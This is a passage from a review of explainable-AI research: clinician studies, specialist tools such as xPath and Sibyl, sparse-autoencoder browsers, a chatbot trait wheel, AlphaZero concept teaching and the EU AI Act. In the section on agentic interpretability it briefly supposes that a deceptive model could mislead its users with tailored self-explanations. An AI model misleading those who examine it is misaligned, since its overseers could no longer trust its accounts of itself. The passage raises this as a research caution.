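Clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half were wrong, so they accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. This apparently severe over-reliance may be overstated, because a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital did with the patient during the pandemic. Some patients were borderline, and a doctor could reasonably disagree with the original decision. The correct predictions also always came first, which may have encouraged clinicians to trust the rest.

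No clinician gave a judgement without AI, and each saw all three explanations before saying whether they agreed. The study therefore can't show whether SHAP, another explanation or the prediction itself persuaded them.

#### A small lead for feature attribution

Brown and colleagues found that participants rated feature attribution highest for trust, understanding the model and understanding the explanation, but only by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. When participants rated the three types of explanation again at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant.

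The researchers also checked whether explanations changed clinicians' views. Participants ranked the five measurements that most indicated danger, then could revise the ranking after each explanation. Feature attribution led to an average of 0.81 changes, rules to 0.68 and counterfactuals to 0.54. Counting changes is better than asking people whether an explanation influenced them, but it can't show whether the changes were improvements, because the ranking had no correct answer.

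The number of measurements also differed between displays, with five to seven in the attribution chart, three to five in the counterfactuals and two to six in the rules. The chart showed the five measurements with the largest contributions, plus any that appeared in the other two explanations for that patient. Some of its influence may have come from showing more measurements.

#### Explanations that disagree

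For the first patient in the Australian interviews, one method's main reason was the vital sign that later set off the hospital's alarm. The other method's reasons did not include it. For the second patient, both methods' reasons included that vital sign but ranked it differently.

The conflict did not trouble most clinicians as long as the alert was correct. They would examine the patient anyway, and some pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same clinical decision. This is sensible if nurses use the explanation only to decide where to look first. But Rahman and colleagues used only correct alerts, so the interviews can't show whether clinicians would notice a false alarm with a plausible-sounding explanation.

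The study also treated an explanation as more correct if it named the vital sign behind the alarm. But that vital sign is a fact about the patient, and a model that predicts trouble up to eight hours ahead may have relied on something else, so the explanation that looked wrong could have been more faithful to the model. The researchers recorded that 12 of the 14 clinicians trusted explanations that fitted their own reasoning, which would favour the plausible explanation over the faithful one whenever the two differ.

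### More relevance, in less space

Clinicians in these studies mostly wanted shorter explanations. In the American survey, 30 of the 39 clinicians preferred to see only the few most important measurements instead of all of them, and 32 of the 38 who answered preferred a short rule to the full list of conditions. Half of the Australian clinicians asked for explanations that were simple, concise and optional.

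They also wanted information missing from the standard charts. Ten of the 14 Australians asked for data they could act on, such as trends in breathing rate or blood pressure, and nine wanted context such as the patient's history. One senior nurse saw little value in an explanation based on length of stay, because everyone on the ward knows that long stays bring complications. That explanation could be accurate, if the model did use length of stay, and an experienced nurse could still learn nothing new from it.

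These requests suggest that specialists want more relevant information rather than more detail about the model. This is consistent with the expertise reversal effect and with the cardiologists' requests for normal ranges and trajectories. It also weakens the assumption that a specialist tool must be complex, since a tool with three well-chosen facts could be more specialised and easier to read than a general-purpose chart with twenty bars.

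Some users want depth. In the American survey, 18 of the 39 respondents wanted several types of explanation together, and pathologists liked being able to trace xPath's grade down to individual cells. Both groups could be asking for a short first screen with evidence behind it. We can't determine how short that screen should be from preferences alone, since a clinician who prefers five measurements may not know what they would have learned from a sixth.

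Relevance also depends on the job. Physicians rated explanations as more important after using them, while nurses' ratings didn't change. Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians use explanations to reason about a diagnosis, whereas nurses more often follow set protocols and need to know what to do next. If so, a single tool for all clinicians may be too general.

Rahman and colleagues conclude from limited evidence that experienced clinicians need explanations less and that the need fades as people get used to a tool. Only two of the 14 participants raised experience as a reason for needing explanations, and a single interview can't show how anyone's needs change over time.

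### Child welfare and online teaching

Outside medicine, Zytek and colleagues worked with child-welfare screeners to build Sibyl, a tool tailored to their work. The designers first identified the screeners' problems with the risk score, such as not knowing what to do when they disagreed with it. They then chose to show how much each factor contributed to a family's score, which is an ordinary feature attribution.

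Most of Sibyl's tailoring was in the factors and how screeners could explore them. Rewording a confusing label, such as the one about siblings, is an easy improvement that doesn't make the explanation less faithful to the model. The team tested Sibyl in separate studies with 12 non-experts and 13 experts. These studies were too small to show whether it led to better decisions about children.

A designer can also build expert concepts into the model before training it. Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024) did this in *InterpretCC*, a type of neural network for which people sort the inputs into groups. For an online course, one group might hold everything about watching videos and another everything about quizzes. A simplified form of the calculation is

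prediction = Σ wₖ(x) · fₖ(xₖ)

Here x is the student's full record, xₖ is the part in group k, and fₖ is a small network that takes only that part as input. The weight wₖ(x) is how much the group counts for this student, and the model sets most weights to zero. An explanation might then be that the prediction came from quiz activity and regular attendance.

Making the groups part of the model's calculation avoids one risk of grouping inputs after training. But each small network is still hard to interpret, so a teacher learns that quizzes mattered without learning how. The model also has to read the student's record to choose the groups, so facts from an unused group may have affected the choice.

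Teachers rated InterpretCC's explanations as more useful and easier to act on than those of other models. Because the teachers were domain experts, their opinions are more relevant than those of the general public. But their ratings are self-reported, so they can't show whether a teacher who followed the explanations would help more students pass.

### The costs of tailoring

The most obvious drawback of building a tool for one profession is the amount of expert time it takes. For xPath, pathologists explained their work, labelled training images, chose the test cases and took part in the evaluation. The training and test images for mitosis alone included 2,261 with a dividing cell. Gu and colleagues wanted better heatmaps, but these would have required someone to mark the exact location of each finding, which they considered extremely laborious.

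The shortage of experts also keeps evaluations small and can make them less independent. One of the 12 people who tested xPath had helped define its requirements. Some parts of the tool went largely untested. Participants couldn't reliably tell one of the eight criteria from inflammation without a further laboratory test, and most found it faster to look for brain invasion without the tool.

xPath may work less well at other hospitals, because the researchers trained its mitosis model on slides from a single medical centre, and other centres stain and scan tissue differently. The design may be easier to reuse than the model. Gu and colleagues expect the same layout to suit other tumours that doctors grade by several criteria, but they haven't tried it. Adapting it to another tumour would require new criteria, new training images and another group of pathologists.

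Professional standards also change. xPath follows guidelines from 2016, and the 2021 edition keeps the same criteria but also uses molecular changes to grade meningiomas. A SHAP chart needs no redesign when a profession revises its rules, although the model it explains might.

Despite these drawbacks, a specialist explanation can meet needs that a general-purpose one can't. Plass and colleagues point out that European rules require makers of diagnostic software to show a scientific link between its output and the patient's condition. For an AI that measures Ki-67, the maker can rely on existing research about Ki-67, but must also show that the AI's figure is the percentage of stained tumour cells. Marking every counted cell on the slide lets the pathologist correct mistakes and shows directly what the figure measures, whereas a heatmap would not be enough to show this.

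### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned domain experts to a domain-specific or a general-purpose explanation tool for the same model and measured their performance. Among the closest studies, the xPath evaluation compared using a specialist tool with working without AI. Dermatologists in another study did slightly better with specialist explanations than with plain AI support, but the study didn't test a general-purpose explanation. The experiment on matching papers to reviewers compared both kinds of method, but its participants weren't the experts who normally do the job.

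Researchers could make the comparison with xPath's existing models. One group of pathologists would see the suggested grade with a heatmap over the slide, and the other would see the same grade with the eight criteria and their evidence. Some cases would have to include features the AI had missed, since participants made all three errors with xPath on cases like that.

Suppose 70% of grades were correct with the heatmap and 85% with the criteria. The researchers would need about 120 gradings in each group, or 240 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while the xPath evaluation collected 32. They would need more if each pathologist graded several cases. At seven minutes per case, 240 gradings would take about 28 hours of pathologists' time.

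## Case reports on tools for the internals of neural networks

xPath can trace a tumour's grade back to single cells, but it has only a heatmap to explain why its neural network took a cell to be dividing. Other tools try to describe what goes on inside a network. Most of the evidence on them comes from demonstrations by their builders. Two exceptions, an experiment with chess grandmasters and one with chatbot users, measured how well people did with the information.

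### Splitting a network's activity into features

A neural network turns each piece of its input into a long list of numbers, and one number rarely stands for one idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few patterns. Researchers call these patterns features, although they aren't inputs like the blood values in a SHAP chart.

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a network that sorts news articles by topic. At the layer they chose, the network represents each word or part of a word with 768 numbers. The autoencoder has 6,144 features and must reproduce the 768 numbers with only eight of them at a time. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, write the calculation as

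x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Here x is the list of numbers, b is a constant, dᵢ is the pattern for feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is. Nearly all of the fᵢ(x) are zero.

The features have no names, so a person or a language model usually labels one by reading the passages that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. In the news network, one feature's strongest examples were all about the Space Shuttle, but its weaker ones included the verb "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. Another feature's strongest examples were about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones were about international conflict in general. A label based on the strongest examples may therefore describe only part of what a feature responds to.

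Millions of features are too many for people to label by hand. EleutherAI, a research group, reports that language models can write labels similar to those people write. It estimates that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

### What Neuronpedia offers without code

Neuronpedia is a free website that lets people explore the insides of language models with no setup. Visitors can search more than 50 million features by label, or type text to see which features respond. They can also steer a model by strengthening a feature and watch how the output changes. They can generate an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to the model's next word, by typing a prompt, clicking a button and waiting a few seconds.

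Understanding the results is harder. On one Neuronpedia page, a language model labeled the feature "the concept of drift". The label could refer to snowdrifts, sliding cars or gradual change, so a visitor has to read the examples or try out sentences to learn what the feature responds to. The page also gives the feature's source as "gemmascope-2-res-262k". A machine-learning expert could work out that this refers to a set of about 262,000 features, but a lay user probably couldn't. Anthropic, the AI company that helped bring attribution graphs to the site, directs researchers to the code for more sophisticated work with them.

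In June 2025, the site's creator, Johnny Lin, reported that users had made almost 5,000 graphs and that the site had reached a record 100,000 API calls (requests from programs) in a day (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). Neither figure is a count of people. A script that looked up every feature in a set of 16,000 would make 16,000 calls, so six or seven such scripts could account for the record. Adoption would also require users to come back, and the figures don't show how many did.

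Neuronpedia once aimed at a wider public. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) describes an early version, a game with pixel art and leaderboards in which players explained what neurons responded to. It collected over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The team closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one part of one research question, and turned to supporting researchers. The players seem to have done well by the game's own scoring, so its closure isn't evidence that the simple version failed with the public. But language models did the scoring, so the high scores don't show that the players understood the network.

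### Tests with users

Nobody appears to have published a user study of Neuronpedia in 2025 or 2026. The closest is a small trial of SAEfarer, a similar browser that Kerrigan and colleagues built for networks that classify text. SAEfarer ranks features by how often the network is right or wrong on the articles that activate them, so users don't have to search all 6,144.

Five PhD students who already knew about sparse autoencoders used SAEfarer to explore the news network for 30 minutes. They gave it an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good". The score is self-reported by people close to the builders' field, and the trial didn't measure how many real faults they found.

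The participants' complaints are more informative than the score. SAEfarer showed only a few words around each activation, but participants wanted the whole article so they could tell whether the network had misclassified it or the dataset had mislabeled it. Some also doubted that the features were good enough to be worth exploring, a problem that changing the interface wouldn't fix.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, take the view that browsers of this kind require specialist expertise, and they built something much simpler for everyday users. They didn't use a sparse autoencoder. For each of six traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, they recorded a chatbot's internal activity when it showed the trait and when it showed the opposite, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a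 direction, v, in the network's activity. If a is the activity just before the chatbot replies, the score for the trait is

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

A coloured wheel shows the six scores and updates with each turn of the conversation.

In a randomised experiment, 246 people predicted a chatbot's behaviour from its written instructions, then talked to it and judged how it had behaved. Those with a wheel did better by 0.36 standard deviations, so a random person with a wheel would beat a random person without one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the wheel made no difference. The wheel also reduced overconfidence, and a wheel that updated during the conversation worked better than one that stayed fixed.

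This result rests on measured performance, but it is less clear how far people can trust the wheel. In the researchers' main check, its scores closely followed the level of each trait requested in the chatbot's instructions (R² of at least 0.90). But chatbots don't always behave as instructed, and that is when people would need the wheel most. The wheel is also simple because its designers chose six traits with everyday names and left out everything else in the network.

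An earlier display for people designing their own chatbots had less effect. It increased trust but didn't change how people revised their designs, according to the MIT Media Lab, where both teams worked.

### Chess concepts without names

Some of what a network has learned may have no everyday name. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They worked as follows:

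1. They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction in the network's activity that scored at least as high for the preferred sequence at every step.
2. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. They removed another 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from AlphaZero's games didn't describe them consistently better than patterns from human games.

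Four grandmasters, all with current or past world championship titles, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
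| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because scores change by whole puzzles, and whole-puzzle changes with this average and this mix of rises and falls have a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. The gain may well be real, but it is less certain than the reported error implies.

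It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, and no grandmaster studied ordinary AlphaZero games for comparison. They may have learned the particular concepts, or just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, although they think players this strong already look for strange moves. They call the study a proof of concept. Their experiment with the weaker AlphaZero did include a comparison, in which the weaker AlphaZero learned much less from randomly chosen positions.

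The grandmasters never saw names for the concepts. Schut and colleagues say the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them, and one of the puzzles shows why. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, let Black chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, and a few moves later White can give up the queen and come out ahead. If the pawn had stayed where it was, White would be losing.

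A label for this might be "provoke a weakness" (an invented example). It would be accurate, but every strong player knows the idea, and the grandmaster still missed the move. Players need to know when the idea justifies sacrificing a queen, which the examples can show.

### Checking features against a biological database

Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model that learned from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. They compared the resulting features with 433 kinds of annotation, such as binding sites and structural patterns, from the protein database Swiss-Prot. Because biologists already had these annotations, Simon and Zou avoided much of the expert labelling that made xPath labour-intensive.

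Up to 2,548 features per layer matched an annotation (F1 score above 0.5), compared with at most 46 of the network's own neurons. In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, no features matched, so the matches reflect something ESM-2 had learned and not just the method.

The scoring was fairly generous, though. One feature responded to only two positions in a protein region hundreds of amino acids long, so by ordinary scoring it detected 1.1% of what it should have. The researchers gave it a perfect score because it responded to those two positions in every such region. That makes sense for recognising the type of region, but a biologist couldn't use the feature to see where the region begins and ends.

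#### Three features with the same label

Matching features to the database also labels them automatically, and three features got the same label, "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel". These receptors are bacterial proteins that take in nutrients, and a beta barrel is a tube-like structure that many other proteins also have. Only one of the features was specific to the receptors, while the other two responded to beta barrels more broadly.

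The label leaves out the F1 scores, which show the difference. If a feature finds every receptor, the fraction of its detections that are receptors is F1 ÷ (2 − F1).

| F1 score | Share of detections that are receptors, if it finds them all |
|---|---|
| 0.998 | over 99% |
| 0.793 | 66% |
| 0.611 | 44% |

Simon and Zou suggest using features to fill in missing annotations. If the third feature activated on an unknown protein, a biologist who relied on the label alone might record the protein as a TonB-dependent receptor, even though more than half of that feature's detections could be something else. Showing the score and a few counterexamples beside the label would help prevent this mistake.

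Longer labels wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Lin describes a feature that an older method had labelled "citation numbers". A newer method also used the word that came next, which was always "8", and produced the shorter and better label "say 8". Lin warns that the newer method may miss subtle patterns in longer texts, though he hadn't yet found a case of this.

Swiss-Prot annotations cover less than 20% of the protein features. For others, Simon and Zou had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write descriptions from 40 example proteins, then tested how well each description predicted its feature's response to proteins. This tests whether a description fits the network, but not whether a biologist could use it. InterPLM's website lets anyone explore the features, but the evidence for its usefulness is a demonstration, with no measurements of biologists at work. *Mechanistic interpretability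 of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a 2026 study of small antibodies, still relied heavily on manual expert analysis to interpret features, and it suggests that a browser like InterPLM would speed this up.

### Letting the model explain itself

A conversation could give each user the detail that a fixed label leaves out. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should explain itself over several turns, learning what the user knows and adapting its explanations accordingly. The AlphaZero study, which Been Kim also worked on, similarly ends by suggesting that players could try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it would respond.

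In the proposal, the model being explained answers questions itself, whereas in TalkToModel a separate program runs the model and reports the result. The model also provides relevant information that the user didn't request. For example, it might tell a biologist who asked about a beta-barrel feature that the feature responds to other barrels too. However, the reliability of its answers depends on how accurately it describes itself.

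Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may trade completeness for interaction. They consider it less suitable for high-stakes safety work where the model might be deceptive, because it depends on the model's cooperation. A dishonest model that knew what its user found convincing could mislead them more effectively than a chart.

The approach is also hard to evaluate, because the user's replies help shape the explanation. Two biologists who asked about the same feature could get quite different accounts, so researchers couldn't rate one fixed explanation as they would a SHAP chart. Replacing the users with language models would make testing easier. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses language models to test models designed for AI agents to read, but leaves open how well the results apply to people.

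Kim and colleagues argue for a research programme but do not report measured benefits to users. Researchers could measure these benefits by testing the users instead of the explanations. For example, biologists who had discussed the three beta-barrel features could predict which of the features would respond to proteins they hadn't seen, and the researchers could compare their scores with those of biologists who had only read the labels.

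## Surveys of who is studied and which tools are adopted

Most research on explanation methods, like the proposal by Kim and colleagues, does not test whether users benefit. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues tried to count how often researchers run such tests.

Researchers spent three months with a librarian refining a search of Scopus, a database of research papers. They searched titles and abstracts for words like "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning", and found 18,254 papers. A second search narrowed these to 253 papers that also had "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each of the 253 papers. They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 had tested a method on people, which is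 0.7% of the papers from the first search.

The true share is almost certainly higher. The second search doesn't include the word "study", so it would miss an abstract that mentions only a "user study". It would also miss an abstract that describes twelve radiologists comparing two heatmaps. Suh and colleagues accept that their search may be imprecise, but point out that even ten times as many tests would bring the share to only 7%.

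Other counts are higher still. For *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences. About 11% of the papers claimed to include a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88%. In an earlier review of 300 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, one in five papers had evaluated a method with users. These counts cover different kinds of paper, so they don't give one reliable figure, but in each of them only a minority of papers included tests on people.

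### Who takes part

*A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models* (Haddouchi and Berrado, 2024) examined random forests, a popular type of model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Of 59 works that proposed ways to explain these models, eight reported usability experiments. Four tested between 10 and 46 people with a background in machine learning, and three tested between 33 and 42 crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. The eighth, the original LIME paper, tested both groups, though not with a random forest.

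None of the eight studies recruited participants for their expertise in the subject of the predictions. But Haddouchi and Berrado wanted methods with broad uses, so they excluded four papers on methods tailored to specific problems and ten that applied existing methods to specific issues. Their survey therefore can't show how often the builders of domain-specific tools test them on domain experts.

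The pattern is similar in research on AI that helps people analyse data. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that only 12 of 41 papers tested their systems with the domain experts they were meant for. The others recruited only crowd workers or data analysts. The total is uncertain because the survey's description of its method gives 37 studies.

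Many papers also report too little about their participants for a reader to judge whom the results apply to. Among the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 didn't give the number of participants. Many didn't report the participants' expertise, where they worked or whether they knew the researchers. Ziadeh and Knoche found that most studies relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge. They recommend reporting job roles, qualifications and years of experience instead, which are harder to inflate than a self-rating.

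Recruitment may also change the results. Ziadeh and Knoche compared studies that found automation bias, a tendency to trust AI recommendations over one's own judgement, with studies that did not. Five of the studies that found it used crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that didn't find it had domain experts do tasks from their own work. Where studies did find it among experts on realistic tasks, the evidence was much weaker.

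Crowd workers may accept an AI's answer to finish quickly, so studies of them could overstate over-reliance among professionals. But this comparison draws on only a few studies, which used different tasks and explanations. Expertise also doesn't remove the problem, since a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy in diagnosing breathing failure.

### Why accessible tools collect more results

Any adult can be a suitable participant in a test of an explanation meant for the public, and an online panel can supply hundreds of participants in a few days, whereas testing a tool for grading brain tumours requires pathologists. This is partly why Truss and colleagues could test their plain-text explanations on 128 people, while Gu and colleagues tested xPath on 12.

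Suppose one explanation helps lay users as much as another helps pathologists. A study with 100 lay users in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.4 standard deviations, which means that a random person with the explanation does better than a random person without it about 61% of the time. With six pathologists in each group, the benefit would have to be about 1.8 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. The person with the explanation would then do better about 90% of the time, and few explanations are likely to help that much.

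A reader who counted favourable studies would therefore find more for accessible tools even if specialist tools were just as good. The lack of significant results for specialist tools is weak evidence against them. But small studies can also make specialist tools look better than they are, because only very large differences reach significance, and these tend to exaggerate the true benefit.

Having more participants doesn't make a test more relevant. Suh and colleagues found some evaluations that only asked people whether something was explainable, and others that compared a new explanation with one containing grammatical errors. Online panels make it cheap to collect hundreds of answers to such questions, which adds to the problem with proxy tasks.

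### Who uses explanations in practice

Evidence of adoption is even harder to find than evidence from tests. Downloads and stated intentions are easier to measure, but neither shows that people kept using a tool in their work.

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who didn't yet use explanations, and the rest described how their organisations had deployed them. Most deployed explanations served machine-learning engineers, who used them to find faults in models before release.

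The study's table of selected uses includes five for engineers and three for domain staff (loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators). All three groups had feature attributions, so general-purpose methods had already reached some domain experts. But the table doesn't show how many loan officers looked at the explanations or whether they kept doing so. Most of the organisations with deployed explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they may have been unusually interested in explaining their models.

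The interviews suggest why engineers were the main users. Explanations often conflicted with what domain experts believed, partly because models rely on patterns that don't reflect causes. An engineer can treat such a conflict as a clue that the model has a fault and retrain it, but a loan officer can't repair the model and still has to decide about the loan. Some organisations had human experts check explanations before showing them to users. Bhatt and colleagues also report that some explanations took too long to compute in real time and that others could expose private data.

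#### Surveys since then

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of the 118 firms that responded used AI, and 81% of those used some explanation method. The most popular methods were feature importance (72%), which ranks a model's inputs, and SHAP (64%).

These figures are shares of firms, so a bank where one data scientist ran SHAP before launching a model would count the same as a bank where every loan officer read a SHAP chart every day. The survey doesn't report who saw the explanations or how often. Using an explanation method also doesn't guarantee understanding, since 46% of firms that used or planned to use AI said they only partly understood their systems, largely because outside companies had supplied the models. The Bank of England says it will run the next survey in 2026.

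Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 users of explanation methods about a recent project. 62% meant their explanations for machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 50% for domain experts and 29% for non-experts (respondents could choose more than one group). This looks like a wider audience than Bhatt and colleagues found, but 24 of the 34 worked in universities and only six in industry. Respondents also reported whom they intended the explanations for, and those people may never have seen them.

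Among respondents, 53% chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47% because it was popular. Only 29% mentioned rigorous research, and 24% mentioned a user-friendly interface for end users. Some 44% had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users.

"Accessible" can therefore mean easy to run or easy to understand. A developer can run SHAP with a few lines of code, but this doesn't make its charts easy for a nurse to understand. SHAP's popularity among firms could come entirely from how easy it is to run. If so, it would not support the claim that easier-to-read explanations reach more people.

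*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. It concludes that companies increasingly adopt toolkits and guidelines for responsible AI, which covers fairness, privacy and safety as well as explanations, but that few of these are tailored to particular products or professions. Low adoption of specialist tools could therefore be partly because few exist.

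Most of this evidence is self-reported. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, while only three reported contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people as they work. Survey respondents may also understand the word "explainability" differently. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) found no agreed definition in its interviews with practitioners and academics who work on language software.

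No comparable survey appears to have counted explanation tools in hospitals. The nearest evidence is Wang and colleagues' report of low adoption of prediction models in anaesthesiology. Anaesthetists can't use explanations of a model their hospital never installed, so low adoption of models is weak evidence about the explanations themselves. A survey could measure use of the explanations separately by including only hospitals where the model is in use and counting how many clinicians still open its explanations after six months.

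### Whether policy guidance helps

Companies or governments could try to improve explanations by telling developers what to provide. In *Beyond SHAP and Anchors* (2025), Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues tested this with 124 graduate students, many of whom had worked as data scientists or software engineers. Each spent about eight hours on explanations for a smartphone app that checks eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. They had to explain both the system as a whole and a single result.

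The researchers randomly assigned each student one of six policies. Three were short statements calling for plain language, a description of the system, the name of whoever was responsible for it, and a clear explanation of each result. The other three added a detailed list of requirements, such as an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users. Some policies gave their purpose as helping people work with the AI, some as preserving people's dignity, and some gave no purpose.

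The purpose had no significant effect. The table shows where the policies as a whole made a difference.

| What students had to provide | Policies that required it | Difference between policies (p) |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the system | All | 0.40 |
| Name of the responsible organisation | All | 0.08 |
| Explanation of the individual result | All | 0.76 |
| Language that end users can follow | All | 0.97 |
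| Evidence of accuracy | Detailed only | 0.60 |
| Limitations and possible misuse | Detailed only | 0.05 |
| Ways to reduce those problems | Detailed only | 0.003 |
| How to report misuse or harm | Detailed only | 0.003 |

Students given the detailed policy covered the last three items more often, though compliance was still low. A developer can add these facts in a sentence or two. Plain language requires rewriting the whole explanation for a different reader, and more detailed instructions about it made no visible difference.

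Almost every student (98%) highlighted parts of the eye photograph with a standard method such as Anchors or LIME. Most intended their explanations for doctors and nurses, and 45% for patients, but the researchers judged only 2% of the explanations clear and accessible to people without technical training. Many images came with no advice on how to read them, and few explanations for patients said what the result meant for them or what to do next. Of the 31 students who claimed to have evidence that their language was accessible, the researchers agreed with two.

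The students had no training in eye disease and no access to doctors or patients, and their course had focused on technical methods. A company with designers and medical advisers might do much better. No nurse or patient read the explanations, so the 2% is based on the researchers' opinion, which they admit may be harsher than that of ordinary users. With so few successes, the experiment had about a 50% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 10%.

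Even so, the results show that a general-purpose method provides only a small part of a useful explanation. The software highlighted a photograph almost automatically, but the image didn't indicate whether a patient should see a doctor. Making an explanation accessible to the public requires knowing its readers, just as making a specialist tool requires knowing the profession. Abba Omar and colleagues recommend practice in writing for particular readers and, ideally, testing explanations on them, but they did not test whether this training works.

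### What the EU AI Act requires

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act are directly relevant to explanations. Article 13 requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that the organisations using them, such as hospitals or banks, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The companies must also supply instructions that cover each system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output.

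Article 86 gives individuals the right to ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of AI's role in a decision and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the organisation bases the decision on the output of a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

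Abba Omar and colleagues describe this as a right to an explanation of the system's output, but the Act's wording refers to the decision. If a bank refused someone a loan after an AI rated them as a poor risk, it would have to explain how it used the rating and why it refused the loan. A SHAP chart might help its staff prepare the explanation, but the article doesn't require one, and a chart alone wouldn't explain what part the rating played. Annex III excludes systems that detect financial fraud from its credit-scoring category, so that category doesn't cover the fraud model.

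Most of these duties have not yet taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 13 is one of these duties. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it depends on the high-risk list, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

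The Act's text doesn't support the claim, made in some clinical papers, that every clinical AI system must explain its reasoning. Medical software is usually high-risk only if it needs an outside assessment under medical-device law, and many simple programs don't. For software that does, Article 13 requires information that lets the hospital interpret the output, but it doesn't prescribe SHAP, a heatmap or any other account of how the model reached a particular answer.

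Article 86 is no broader for most patients, because Annex III doesn't list diagnostic software in general, though it does list systems for emergency triage and for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. If a company sold the heart-failure model as a medical device, it would probably have to tell cardiologists how accurate the score is and when not to rely on it. A patient would probably have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a score of 83%, although other laws might provide one. For example, the EU's data-protection law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions.

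Neither article favours general-purpose or domain-specific tools, but Article 13 makes the needs of professional users a legal matter, which could encourage companies to add the normal ranges and context that clinicians ask for. There is little sign so far that regulation drives the choice of method. Only three of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed gave compliance as a goal of their explanations.
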